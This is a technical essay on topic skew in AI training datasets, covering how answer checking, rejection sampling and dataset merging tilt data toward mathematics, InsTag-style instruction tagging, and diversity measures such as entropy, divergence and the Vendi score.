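A program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with a known one, or run code against tests, but it can't check a poem or career advice as simply. Developers can therefore generate mathematics and code in bulk and discard the failures without paying anyone to read them. For OpenThoughts-114K, an early dataset in their series, Guha and colleagues kept mathematics and code responses only if they passed such checks. The finished set had 89,000 mathematics examples, 20,000 code, 4,000 science and 1,000 puzzles.

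The most extreme numbers come from *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), a paper by researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA. They collected problems from the forums of Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. They removed proofs, multiple-choice questions and yes-or-no questions, possibly because proofs have no final answer to compare and the other two kinds are easy to guess. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, attempted each remaining problem 16 times, and a Qwen mathematics model attempted it 64 times. Another model compared the results with the forum's answer, and the researchers dropped solutions that did not match. If the forum gave no usable answer, they used the most common answer among the attempts.

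One problem could thus supply as many as 80 pairs. The finished dataset has 33.0 million pairs, of which 66.8% (22.1 million) are mathematics, 30.6% code, 2.1% science and 0.12% (about 40,000) chat. The focus on reasoning was deliberate, but the exact share of mathematics seems to result from the number of attempts. Code grew in the same way. 28,904 distinct programming questions became about 488,000 Python solutions with written-out reasoning, roughly 17 per question.

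It is tempting to conclude that mathematics gains because its answers survive checking. Taken alone, though, checking reduces its share. Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *FLAMES*, generated 150,000 mathematics problems and had a model solve each one three times. These are the numbers of problems that survived different filters:

| Rule for keeping a problem | Problems kept | Survival rate |
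|---|---|---|
| All three answers agree | 45,000 | 30% |
| A model judges it solvable | 70,000 | 47% |
| At least two answers agree | 90,000 | 60% |
| No filter | 150,000 | 100% |

If mathematics were 30% of a mixed dataset and only the mathematics had to pass the strictest rule, which rejects 70% of problems, its share would fall to 11%. Checking still leads to mathematics-heavy data because it makes generating extra problems worthwhile. A developer can replace the rejected problems and have some confidence in the ones that pass.

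New arithmetic problems are also easy to make. Seegmiller and colleagues compared ten existing methods, including paraphrasing a problem, writing new ones from a list of key concepts, and revising a problem to make it harder. They added their own method, which inserts distracting information without changing the information needed to solve the problem. Rewriting an arithmetic problem in any of these ways gives another problem with a definite answer. Making a request for holiday ideas harder is less straightforward, and the new request still has no answer to check.

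Subjects can become checkable as tools improve. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's researchers had a model translate theorems from online mathematics communities into about 550,000 statements in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. Another model tried to prove them, and the Lean compiler checked its proofs. This produced 920,000 examples of proof problems, a type the earlier project had thrown out.

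Strict checking may not be necessary. Guha and colleagues tested many ways of filtering answers and found none that clearly beat keeping them all, so they did not filter answers for their largest dataset, OpenThoughts3-1.2M. Seegmiller and colleagues also got better results from all 150,000 problems than from the 45,000 that passed the strictest rule. When they cut every set to 45,000 problems, the filters made almost no difference. OpenThoughts3 is still 71% mathematics. Guha and colleagues chose that ratio to follow its predecessor, OpenThoughts2-1M, which had taken 600,000 checked examples from a single public mathematics dataset. The supply of checked mathematics may therefore have influenced the mix in OpenThoughts3, even though its own answers were not filtered.

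### Skew towards easy problems

Answer checking can also skew a dataset toward easy questions within one topic. Rejection sampling means generating several responses to a question and keeping only the correct ones. If a model makes M attempts at a question and is right with probability q each time, an average of Mq responses remain. With ten attempts, an easy question with q = 0.9 keeps nine responses on average. A hard question with q = 0.05 keeps an average of 0.5, and there is about a 60% chance that it keeps none and drops out of the dataset.

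*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in part of MetaMathQA, the mathematics dataset built from GSM8K and MATH. The hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels has the most training questions, but it supplied only 10.5% of the finished examples. For 51.1% of the questions at that level, the MetaMathQA subset contained no correct generated response. The bias was weaker for GSM8K, where most questions are easy enough for a model to solve in a few attempts.

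Counting topics would not reveal a shift towards easier problems, because every example is still mathematics. If some branches of mathematics are harder for the responder than others, the balance between branches will shift as well. Llama-Nemotron's fixed number of attempts per problem probably creates the same bias.

Tong and colleagues corrected the bias toward easy questions by having the model make more attempts at hard ones. In one version, the model keeps trying until each question has 40 correct responses. In the other, the target rises in proportion to the model's failure rate, up to 192 for the hardest questions, with at least one response for every question. Both versions limit the number of attempts, since a few questions may never yield enough correct responses. The approach is feasible because the seven-billion-parameter model they used could solve at least 90% of a sample of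 MATH test problems when it had more than 100 tries at each. The two resulting datasets have about 590,000 examples each.

### Merging public datasets

Merging adds up the number of examples on each topic. For two datasets with n₁ and n₂ examples, and shares p₁ and p₂ for some topic, the combined share is

(n₁p₁ + n₂p₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

When datasets are merged, the larger one has more effect on the topic shares. Adding a dataset that contains only mathematics raises the share of mathematics unless it was already 100%. *Reasoning with OmniThought* (2025) describes merging OpenThoughts2-1M, which has about 640,000 problems in several subjects, with DeepMath-103K, which has 103,000, all in mathematics. If mathematics made up 60% of the first set (an invented figure), the merger would raise its share to about 66%.

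Mixing datasets can be a deliberate way to increase the share of certain topics. Magpie-Align, the project that distributes Magpie's datasets, offers 150,000 conversations on mathematics, code and reasoning, and recommends mixing them with 300,000 general ones. These three subjects then make up at least a third of the mixture. Magpie's other datasets contain little reasoning.

The topic shares of large collections depend on which datasets are publicly available. The K2 Team's collection has 16.6 million examples from 30 public datasets, most of them released by NVIDIA. Adding up the team's counts gives 4.5 million examples, or 27%, for mathematics and logic. Another 3.4 million come from multilingual datasets. NVIDIA made multilingual data for other Nemotron models by translating its English post-training data, so some of these examples may be translated mathematics, and the true share of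 mathematics could be higher. The team did not remove duplicates across datasets, so a popular problem may be counted several times.

### Domain counts in recent datasets

Datasets made to train reasoning have far more mathematics than broader ones. *MMFineReason* (2026), which pairs questions with images, has the largest share here, at 79.4% of 1.8 million examples. Its developers call this weighting strategic, arguing that the base model already perceives images well and that more general data often adds little to reasoning. Even so, most of the mathematics came from one existing dataset of 1.27 million examples.

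| Dataset | Mathematics | Code | Science | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MMFineReason* | 79.4% | 0% | 13.8% | 2.2% |
| OpenThoughts-114K | 78% | 18% | 4% | 0% |
| OpenThoughts3-1.2M | 71% | 21% | 8% | 0% |
| *Llama-Nemotron* | 66.8% | 30.6% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| *K2-Horizon*, public sets | 27% | 10% | 17% | 37% |
| *Tucano 2 Cool* | 3.1% | 0.3% | Not listed | 80.1% |

The rows omit smaller categories such as puzzles, and "general" covers different things in each row. For K2-Horizon it includes chat, other languages, safety and finance. The Tucano figures are shares of tokens, and the rest are shares of examples.

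NVIDIA's mixes have changed since Llama-Nemotron. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) lists 2.0 million science examples and 1.5 million each for mathematics and conversation. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) lists 2.7 million for science and more than 9.5 million for general chat, including 4.6 million from an earlier project whose prompts came from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which used over seven million examples, NVIDIA deliberately gave a much larger share to agentic tasks, in which a model works through several steps with tools. The developers of *Olmo 3* (2025) used experiments to help choose their mix. They started from 100,000 examples based on an older model's data, and their final sources included extra chat prompts from WildChat and the science questions from OpenThoughts3.

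Published counts do not always match what the student sees in training. NVIDIA trained one Llama-Nemotron model on the full dataset, but took the smallest through three stages, starting with only mathematics, code and science and ending with a smaller blend for chat, instruction following and tool use. Developers can also draw from some categories more often than others. If category i has sampling weight wᵢ and its training sequences average Lᵢ tokens, *TrajLong* (2026) gives its expected share of training tokens as

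wᵢLᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼLⱼ

In that project's data, tool calling has 707,052 records and software engineering has 5,115, a ratio of 138 to 1. In the tokens used for training, the ratio was less than 4 to 1, because the software engineering records are about 11 times as long on average and the developers sampled them far more heavily relative to their number.

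## How InsTag labels instructions

Counting the mathematics in a dataset is easy when its developers assembled it from separate mathematics, code and chat files. Alpaca and WildChat have no such divisions, so someone has to label each instruction first. *#InsTag* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced InsTag, which uses a language model to attach short intent tags, such as "food recommendation" or "error handling", to each instruction. A series of clean-up steps then turns those tags into a common vocabulary.

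### Open-ended tags

Researchers at Alibaba had ChatGPT tag the instructions in 17 public datasets. These included Alpaca, UltraChat, ShareGPT (conversations that people had with ChatGPT and other chatbots), the mathematics datasets GSM8K and MATH, and several sets of programming problems. ChatGPT listed tags for each instruction and briefly explained each one, which made the tags easier to check. In conversations, it tagged each of the user's messages separately.

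The researchers let ChatGPT write its own tags because they thought a fixed list could not cover everything people ask chatbots. For "List 3 breakfast foods that are healthy", it produced "food recommendation", "quantity" and "health". These are a task, a constraint and a subject, respectively, so InsTag's tag counts do not measure subjects alone.

Lu and colleagues describe the tags as fine-grained, but in their prompt they requested "coarse-grained tags" and gave "Spelling and Grammar Check" and "Cosplay" as examples. An algebra problem could reasonably get "mathematics", "algebra" or both.

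### Cleaning up the vocabulary

This freedom produced over 100,000 distinct tags, according to the paper's description of the clean-up, though another passage says over 12,000. The researchers first dropped every tag that appeared fewer than 20 times, which left 8,541.

InsTag then merged variants of the same words, using a program that changed capitals to lower case, replaced special characters with spaces and cut each word down to its root (stemming). For example, "Information Retrieval" and "information_retrieve" became the same tag. This reduced the vocabulary to 7,157 tags. InsTag had already removed rare tags, so some useful ones may have been lost. If ChatGPT wrote a label in three different ways, 15 times each, all three versions would be removed despite having 45 uses in total.

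To merge tags with similar meanings, the researchers used PhraseBERT, a model that produces embeddings of short phrases, and DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm. For example, "request for information" and "request for additional information" both became "information request". DBSCAN joins items that lie close together and extends each cluster through their neighbours, so two tags that are not very similar can end up in one cluster if a chain of intermediate tags connects them.

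This step left 6,587 tags. The paper gives the threshold as a minimum similarity of 0.05, but that would allow almost any two tags to merge. Only 570 tags disappeared, so 0.05 was more likely the maximum distance between neighbours.

Finally, the researchers looked for tags that almost always occurred together, using an algorithm called FP-Growth. It finds rules of the form "instructions with tag A also have tag B". The support of a rule is the number of instructions with both tags, and its confidence is

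n(A and B) / n(A)

where n is a number of instructions. The researchers required a support of at least 40 and a confidence of at least 99%, and found 1,772 rules. Suppose 5,000 instructions have the tag "math problem" and 4,960 of them also have "mathematics". The confidence is 99.2%, so the rule qualifies. The reverse rule might not. If 20,000 instructions have "mathematics", only 24.8% of them have "math problem" as well.

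The problem about James and his five packs of beef shows how the steps work together. The tags in this table are invented, but merging "math problem" into "mathematics" is one of the paper's examples.

| Stage | Tags on the beef problem | Distinct tags in all datasets |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's output | Mathematics; Math Problem; Cost_Calculation; Beef Purchase Arithmetic | Over 100,000 |
| Drop rare tags | Mathematics; Math Problem; Cost_Calculation | 8,541 |
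| Merge word forms | mathematics; math problem; cost calculation | 7,157 |
| Merge similar meanings | mathematics; math problem; price calculation | 6,587 |
| Merge tags that occur together | mathematics; price calculation | Not reported |

The problem starts with four tags and ends with two, although the instruction itself has not changed.

### How accurate are the tags?

In *#INSTAG*, the conference version of the paper, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested the tags for precision and consistency. For precision, a judge saw an instruction with all its tags, and a single wrong tag made the whole case a failure. For consistency, a judge saw one tag with several instructions that carried it and checked whether the tag's meaning changed between them. GPT-4 judged 2,000 cases of each kind and passed 96.1% for precision and 86.6% for consistency.

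The precision test fails an instruction if any of its tags is wrong. If instructions average 4.5 tags and errors are independent, a 96.1% pass rate means that about 99% of individual tags are right. But the test doesn't check for missing tags. A compound-interest problem tagged only "finance" would pass, and a count of mathematics tags would leave it out. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT may not supply every suitable tag and that the clean-up may remove others.

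Inconsistent tags can also distort a topic count. If "analysis" refers to calculus in one instruction and literary criticism in another, the tag's frequency does not show how often either subject appears.

Three people also judged 40 of the 4,000 cases, and their majority vote passed every one. If those 40 were split evenly between the two tests, each test had 20. Passing all 20 is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to 14%. GPT-4 judged that 13.4% of the consistency cases failed, so the human sample is too small to show that the tags are any better than that. The sample for any one subject is even smaller, for example four cases if a tenth of the 40 were mathematics.

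The paper also measures how well the judges agreed, using kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each judge passes a case. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Test | The three people with one another | Their majority with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.47 | 0.92 |
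| Consistency | 0.73 | 0.75 |

These values cannot come from the 40 cases alone. If the human majority passes every case, its rate of agreement with GPT-4 equals the share of cases that GPT-4 passes. The agreement expected by chance is the same, so kappa would be zero, or undefined if GPT-4 also passed every case.

The calculation probably included cases that the researchers had spoiled by substituting similar but wrong tags or unrelated instructions. GPT-4 passed only 6.1% of the spoiled precision cases, and the human majority passed none. For the spoiled consistency cases, the figures were 7.8% and 14.3%. The judges were therefore not approving everything. But judges who agree about planted errors may still disagree about borderline cases, such as whether a question about a shopping bill counts as mathematics. The score of 0.47 shows that the three people often disagreed about precision,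 even though their majority passed all the original cases.

### InsTagger

Running ChatGPT over a large dataset is expensive, so Lu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B to imitate it. They had 773,511 instructions with cleaned-up tags and explanations, and held back 1,000 of them for testing. They trained the model, called InsTagger, for one pass through the data because further passes led to overfitting.

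The InsTag paper compared InsTagger's tags with ChatGPT's using the F1 score, which is twice the number of matching tags divided by the total number of tags from both models. The score was 31.8% when only exact matches counted and 73.4% when tags with an embedding similarity above 0.8 also counted. If ChatGPT tags the beef problem "mathematics" and "price calculation", and InsTagger tags it "mathematics" and "cost calculation", the exact score is 50%, but the looser score is probably 100%.

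The looser score is more relevant to a count of broad subjects, since both calculation tags belong to mathematics. Neither score measures whether ChatGPT's tags were right. The test instructions came from the same datasets as the training instructions, so InsTagger may do worse on newer data.

### Tag coverage and tag complexity

Lu and colleagues use the tags to describe a whole dataset with two numbers:

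tag coverage = distinct tags in the dataset / all known tags

tag complexity = total tags attached / number of instructions

InsTag's term for coverage is "diversity". Complexity is the average number of tags per request, on the assumption that more complicated requests have more tags. The breakfast request has three tags, so a dataset in which every request had that many would have a complexity of 3.

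Larger datasets generally had higher coverage and complexity. The exceptions were mathematics and code datasets, which had low coverage, as expected for specialised data, but relatively high complexity. GSM8K has thousands of problems but contains only 11% of the tags found in ShareGPT, and MATH contains 8%. LIMA, with 1,000 hand-picked prompts on varied subjects, contains 15%. ShareGPT contains 99% of GSM8K's tags and 96% of MATH's.

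The high complexity is harder to interpret, because mathematics problems may combine more requirements than other instructions, or ChatGPT may describe them with more near-synonyms. Lu and colleagues found that redundant groups of tags occurred mainly in mathematics and coding. Their 99% rule does not merge tags that occur together 95% of the time, so these still raise the average number of tags.

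A conversation's length also affects its tag count. When Lu and colleagues chose fine-tuning data with many tags, they counted tags over the whole conversation, so a long exchange could collect tags from many messages. Their 6,000 chosen conversations averaged 16.56 tags, compared with 4.48 in the original pool. In *MIG*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) suggest that tag counts favour long conversations over mathematics and code examples, which usually have only one turn. Selecting data by tag count could therefore reduce the share of mathematics, even though mathematics instructions have relatively many tags for their length.

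*TAG-INSTRUCT* (Zhu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) also uses tag counts to measure difficulty. It makes instructions harder by adding tags and having a model rewrite the instructions to match, then counts InsTagger's tags to measure the increase in complexity. This measure is partly circular because it counts what the method adds.

### Why coverage cannot detect skew

Coverage measures whether a tag appears, but not how often. Suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 tags, including mathematics, and two datasets each have 10,000 instructions, with one tag per instruction.

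| | Concentrated set | Even set |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics instructions | 9,001 | 10 |
| Instructions for each of the other 999 tags | 1 | 10 |
| Share of mathematics | 90.01% | 0.1% |
| Tag coverage | 100% | 100% |
| Tag complexity | 1 | 1 |

Both datasets have perfect coverage scores and identical complexity, so these two measures don't show that one dataset is nine-tenths mathematics. Their entropy differs because it takes the frequency of every tag into account.

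Coverage can also change a great deal when the topic shares change little. Deleting 500 of the non-mathematics instructions from the concentrated set would reduce coverage from 100% to 50%, but would raise the share of mathematics only from 90.0% to 94.7%.

A dataset can also cover fewer tags simply because it is small. Lu and colleagues pooled four datasets, which together had 306,044 conversations and 6,398 tags. A random sample of 6,000 conversations covered 71.9% of the tags. Random sampling leaves topic shares unchanged on average, so most of the missing tags were probably missing because they were rare. A difference in coverage between a small dataset and a large one is therefore partly due to their sizes.

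### How tagging can change the share of mathematics

Tag frequencies can reveal skew that coverage cannot, but they depend on how finely the tagger divides each subject. Suppose 300 of 1,000 instructions are about mathematics. The tagger gives 120 of them the tag "mathematics" and the other 180 only narrower tags, such as "algebra" or "probability". The tag "mathematics" then has a share of 12%, and the true share of 30% appears only when the instructions with narrower tags are counted too. If the dataset also had 150 coding questions, all with the single tag "programming", that tag would have a share of 15% and code would look like the larger subject.

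Dropping rare tags can make the undercount permanent. If those 180 instructions had 12 narrow tags, each used 15 times, a threshold of 20 would delete all 12. The instructions would have no tags left, and adding up the narrower tags would no longer correct the undercount.

The result also depends on whether instructions or tags are counted. Suppose the 300 mathematics instructions have four mathematical tags each, and the other 700 have two tags each on other subjects. Mathematics makes up 30% of the instructions but 1,200 of the 2,600 tags, or 46%. If the clean-up then merges the four tags on each mathematics instruction into two, mathematics falls to 600 of 2,000 tags, or 30%. The share of instructions with at least one mathematical tag is 30% both before and after the clean-up.

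Merging can also cause errors in that count, depending on which tag survives. In the paper's examples, "mathematics" replaces the pair "mathematics" and "math problem", but "for loop" replaces "loop" and "for loop". If "fraction addition" replaced the pair "mathematics" and "fraction addition", instructions with both tags would be missing from a count of "mathematics". Clustering by meaning can instead inflate the count. If it grouped "calorie calculation" with "calculation", and someone counted the whole cluster as mathematics, the count would include questions about diets.

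An outdated set of tags can also distort a topic's measured share. The original tags come from datasets available in 2023, and Lu and colleagues caution that they mainly analyzed English. Suppose a newer dataset of 1,000 instructions has 200 on mathematics and 300 on using software tools, and no tag fits the latter. If the analyst leaves out untagged instructions, mathematics appears to make up 200 of 700, or 29%, instead of 20%. If an older tagger labels proofs written in the programming language Lean only as programming, the analyst could instead undercount mathematics.

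InsTagger can write tags that were not in its original vocabulary. Chen and colleagues ran it on Tulu 3, a dataset of 939,000 examples released in 2024. After they removed the rarest tags, 9,471 remained, so at least 2,884 were not among the original 6,587. Merging similar tags reduced the total to 6,738. Some of the new tags may cover new subjects, but others are probably rewordings of old tags.

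### What later taggers changed

InsTag labels the instruction without looking at the response. *Beyond IID* (2024) gave both the instruction and the response to Qwen-1.5-72B, a much larger open model than InsTagger, and asked for the knowledge and skills needed to complete the dialogue. Including the response could raise the measured share of mathematics. For example, a question about how much paint a bedroom needs looks like home improvement, but the response may be mostly arithmetic.

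Chen and colleagues kept InsTagger but changed how they used its tags. In a coverage score, "algebra" is as distinct from "linear equations" as from "poetry", so they linked tags with similar embeddings. An example with one tag then also counts partly towards the tags linked to it. They also selected training data using vocabularies of 839 to 6,738 tags and got the best results with 4,531, but they found no reason to expect one size to suit every dataset. Choosing a vocabulary this way optimises a model's performance, which may not give the best categories for measuring topic shares.

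Another approach is to make the tags much narrower and then group them. In *From Tags to Trees*, Niu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a GPT model propose tags for an instruction and its response, then check them and suggest improvements for up to three rounds. The prompts allow at most five tags and rule out vague or broad ones such as "Math" and "Probability", but accept "Discrete Event Probability". They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B as a tagger on 53,000 examples labelled this way.

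Narrow tags can be inaccurate. One example in the prompt is a request for the greatest common divisor of 84 and 60. Its tags include the Euclidean algorithm, but the supplied answer uses prime factorisation instead.

Niu and colleagues then tagged seven million examples and arranged the tags in a tree with ten levels. At each level, an algorithm grouped similar tags, and a language model named the groups and moved misplaced tags. "Matrix decomposition", for instance, belongs under "linear algebra". *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets* (2025) describes a simpler two-level system of narrow tags within broad domains. In either system, an analyst can count the examples about mathematics by adding up everything under that heading.

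A tag in the wrong branch would still distort the total. A language model approved 96% of a sample of 200 links between a tag and its parent group. If every link had a 96% chance of being correct and errors were independent, a tag five links below "mathematics" would have about an 82% chance that all five links were correct.

Niu and colleagues also compared their tagger with InsTagger on 100 instructions that had reference tags, using GPT-4.1 as the judge.

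| Measure | InsTagger | Niu and colleagues' tagger |
|---|---|---|
| Reference tags covered | 45% | 76% |
| Tags judged accurate | 25% | 82% |
| Tags judged specific enough | 13% | 78% |

The 25% is compatible with the 96.1% precision in the original InsTag study. That study evaluated ChatGPT's cleaned-up tags rather than InsTagger's, and it accepted broad tags that fitted the instruction. The newer test counts overly broad tags as wrong, so "mathematics" could be marked wrong for an algebra problem. That rule is reasonable for selecting examples of a particular technique, but an analyst measuring how much of a dataset is mathematics needs the broad tag.

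## Calculating topic skew and what published datasets show

To measure skew, researchers count a dataset's topic labels and compare the counts with a reference. Published figures are hard to compare because researchers use different taggers and category lists. Some measure only how widely the instructions spread out, not how they divide among topics.

### Topic shares and entropy

If nᵢ of a dataset's N instructions belong to topic i, the topic share is pᵢ = nᵢ / N. The top-k share is the sum of the k largest topic shares. It shows how far a few topics dominate, but ignores how the rest of the dataset is divided. Entropy takes every share into account:

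H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The entropy H of the topic shares is 0 if every instruction is on the same topic and ln K if K topics have equal shares. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The effective number of topics, exp(H), is easier to interpret because it is the number of equally common topics that would give the same entropy.

Take an invented dataset with 12 topics, in which mathematics has 70% of the instructions, coding 15%, and ten other topics 1.5% each.

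| Topic | Share | Contribution to entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 70% | 0.250 |
| Coding | 15% | 0.285 |
| Ten other topics together | 15% | 0.630 |
| Total | 100% | 1.16 |

The effective number of topics is exp(1.16), or about 3.2 out of 12. The top-1 share is 70%, the top-2 share 85% and the top-3 share 86.5%.

The ten small topics make up only 15% of the instructions but contribute more than half of the entropy. Removing all ten would halve the effective number, from 3.2 to 1.6, but would raise the share of mathematics only from 70% to 82%. An analyst who mainly wants to know whether one subject dominates should therefore also check the top-1 share.

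Both measures depend on the list of categories. Splitting mathematics into seven equal branches would give the same instructions 12.5 effective topics out of 18. Merging the ten small topics into "other" would give 2.3 out of 3. Two effective numbers are comparable only if they were calculated with the same categories.

Entropy estimated from a small sample also tends to be too low, because the sample can miss rare topics. With K topics and N labels, the average shortfall is roughly (K − 1) / 2N. For 12 topics and 1,000 instructions, that is about 0.006 nats, which is too little to matter. For InsTag's 6,587 tags and 20,000 labels, it is about 0.16 nats, which would lower the effective number of tags by about 15%.

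### Distance from a reference

Entropy does not depend on which topic is the largest. If mathematics and coding swapped shares in the invented dataset, its entropy would still be 1.16. Measuring topic skew requires a reference distribution with shares qᵢ.

One common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ). It becomes infinite if the dataset has even one instruction on a topic that the reference lacks, so it would be useless with a test such as GSM8K as the reference. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing both distributions with their average, mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ) / 2:

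JSD = ½ Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / mᵢ)

A topic with a zero share adds nothing to the corresponding sum. The result is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2, or 0.693 nats, for distributions with no topic in common. For the invented dataset, four references give four different answers:

| Reference | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|
| Only mathematics | 0.12 |
| Same shares, with mathematics and coding swapped | 0.19 |
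| Equal shares for all 12 topics | 0.27 |
| Writing 62%, coding 7%, mathematics 6%, nine others sharing 25% | 0.36 |

The dataset is furthest from the last reference, which roughly resembles WildChat. The divergence does not show which topics cause the difference, so it helps to list the ratios pᵢ / qᵢ beside it. Mathematics' share of the dataset is nearly 12 times its share of the WildChat-like reference, while writing's share is about a fortieth of its share there.

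Merging categories can lower the divergence but never raise it, so a comparison of two or three broad groups gives a lower bound. This is useful when papers publish only some of their category counts. Sampling error raises the divergence on average. With K topics, a random sample of N instructions from the reference itself has an average divergence of about (K − 1) / (8N), or 0.001 nats for 12 topics and 1,000 instructions.

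### Several tags on one instruction

These formulas assume that every instruction has one topic. Intent taggers often assign several, and then there are at least four ways to count topics. Suppose a dataset has 100 instructions. Fifty are pure mathematics, with three mathematical tags each. Twenty are questions about loans and savings, with one finance tag and one mathematical tag each. Thirty are writing requests, with one tag each.

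| Counting rule | Mathematics | Finance | Writing | Effective topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main topic only | 50% | 20% | 30% | 2.8 |
| Each instruction divided among its tags | 60% | 10% | 30% | 2.5 |
| At least one tag on the topic | 70% | 20% | 30% | Not defined |
| Share of all tags | 77% | 9% | 14% | 2.0 |

With the same tags, the share of mathematics ranges from 50% to 77% depending on how the analyst counts instructions. If the analyst counts an instruction under every topic for which it has at least one tag, the percentages add up to 120%, so the entropy formula no longer applies. Dividing each instruction equally among its tags keeps the total at 100%. For example, an instruction with four tags, one of them mathematical, counts as a quarter of an instruction for mathematics.

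The right rule for counting an instruction with several topics depends on the purpose of the count. To find out how many examples involve mathematics at all, an analyst would count every instruction with at least one mathematical tag. To compare the dataset with a user log that gives each message one category, the analyst would count only each instruction's main topic. *Beyond IID*, which describes the tagging of nine million instructions, includes an instruction that requires both programming and biology, and a single category would leave out one of these subjects.

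Clustering whole instructions is another way to give each one a single topic. BERTopic, a widely used program for this, computes an embedding for every text and groups texts whose embeddings are close together. In *From Macro to Micro*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) contrast this with InsTag's approach, noting that a typical instruction has one cluster but about four tags. Cluster shares add up to 100% if every instruction gets a cluster, but someone still has to decide which clusters count as mathematics.

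### Infinity Instruct's two levels of tags

In *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets*, researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence pooled about seven million public examples and tagged them with a two-level system to find poorly covered areas. They then used the pool to make Infinity Instruct Subject, a synthetic dataset of about 1.5 million instructions.

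Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba, tagged each query and its response with the knowledge and skills needed. The researchers merged tags whose embeddings had a similarity above 0.91, keeping the most frequent wording, and then merged further groups with the DBSCAN clustering algorithm. They then dropped tags with fewer than 100 uses, which left 21,378. This order, unlike InsTag's, allows rare variants of a label to be merged before the cut-off.

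For the upper level, GPT-4 sorted the 1,000 most frequent tags into broad domains, and Qwen then assigned every narrow tag to a domain. Even these broad domains overlap. In the researchers' example, a word problem about finding the distance left after someone has walked 8 metres, three-eighths of a journey, belongs to both "Mathematical Ability" and "Logical Reasoning".

The 1,000 tags that determined the domains were less than 5% of the vocabulary, so a subject found only among rarer tags may have no suitable domain. Putting a tag in the wrong domain can also affect many instructions. If Qwen put a common tag such as "data analysis" under mathematics instead of programming, every instruction with that tag would count toward mathematics.

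The researchers also counted how many other tags each tag appeared with. Most appeared with few others and a small number with very many, roughly following a power law. They give the example of data analysis, which often needs both mathematical reasoning and coding. If mathematical reasoning is one of the tags that appear with very many others, a count of every instruction that carries it will include many whose main subject is something else.

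### Measures of spread

Many researchers assess diversity without assigning subjects to instructions. They compute an embedding for each instruction and measure how the points spread out. Xu and colleagues did this for Magpie-Pro and three other synthetic sets, Alpaca, Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, using t-SNE, a method that draws points with hundreds of coordinates on a flat map and is designed to keep close neighbours together. The area covered by Magpie-Pro included those of the other three, which they took as a sign that its topics were broader or more diverse.

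The outline of such a map is a poor measure of topic shares. In a plot of 20,000 instructions from the invented dataset, each topic with a 1.5% share would have 300 points, enough for a visible island, so the map could cover the same area as one drawn from 12 equal topics. Island size is also a poor measure, because t-SNE tends to expand dense clusters and shrink sparse ones.

The nearest-neighbour distance, which Xu and colleagues also use, has the weakness described earlier, since it can be high for a set that contains only varied algebra problems. It also tends to fall as a dataset grows, because more points leave less space between them, so a fair comparison needs samples of equal size.

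The average distance between all pairs of instructions responds more to skew. If the distance is 0 within a topic and 1 between topics, the average is 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ², which is 0.49 for the invented dataset and 0.92 for 12 equal topics. Real embeddings also separate instructions within a topic, so the average reflects skew less closely. Li and colleagues include this average among six measures of diversity. Most of the others measure wording, such as the proportion of distinct word sequences. One is entropy, but they calculate it from token frequencies, so its value cannot be compared with topic entropy.

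Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng proposed the Vendi score in 2022. It starts from a table of similarities between every pair of n instructions, with 1 for an instruction compared with itself. After dividing the table by n, one calculates its eigenvalues λⱼ, which are non-negative for a suitable similarity measure and add up to 1. The score is

exp(−Σⱼ λⱼ ln λⱼ)

If instructions on the same topic had a similarity of 1 and all other pairs had 0, the non-zero eigenvalues would be the topic shares, so the Vendi score of the invented dataset would be its effective number of topics, 3.2. If the seven branches of mathematics instead counted as separate topics, the score would be 12.5. A high Vendi score can therefore come from variety within one dominant subject.

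### Spatial entropy and a dominant topic

Infinity Instruct uses a measure called spatial entropy. It projects the embeddings of 20,000 instructions from each of four datasets onto a flat map with t-SNE and divides the map into a grid of 200 by 200 cells. Spatial entropy is the entropy formula with cells in place of topics, so pᵢ is the fraction of instructions in cell i.

| Dataset | Spatial entropy |
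|---|---|
| Alpaca | 4.366 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 4.649 |
| Magpie | 4.978 |
| Infinity Instruct Subject | 5.023 |

The researchers conclude that their dataset is the most uniform and diverse. They had chosen its seeds partly for rarity, including every instruction with a tag that occurred fewer than 200 times, so a wide spread is plausible. But spatial entropy does not reveal whether one topic dominates. If no cell contains two topics, it splits into two parts:

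spatial entropy = H + Σᵢ pᵢ Hᵢ

H is the entropy of the topic shares, and Hᵢ is the entropy of the cells within topic i. High values of Hᵢ can offset a low H.

Suppose the mathematics in the invented dataset is varied enough to fill 150 cells evenly, while each of the other 11 topics fills ten. The comparison is a balanced dataset in which all 12 topics have equal shares and each fills ten cells. The Vendi score calculation assumes that instructions in the same cell are identical and those in different cells are completely dissimilar.

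| Measure | Skewed dataset | Balanced dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mathematics | 70% | 8.3% |
| Effective topics | 3.2 | 12 |
| Cells with at least one instruction | 260 | 120 |
| Spatial entropy | 5.36 | 4.79 |
| Vendi score | 213 | 120 |

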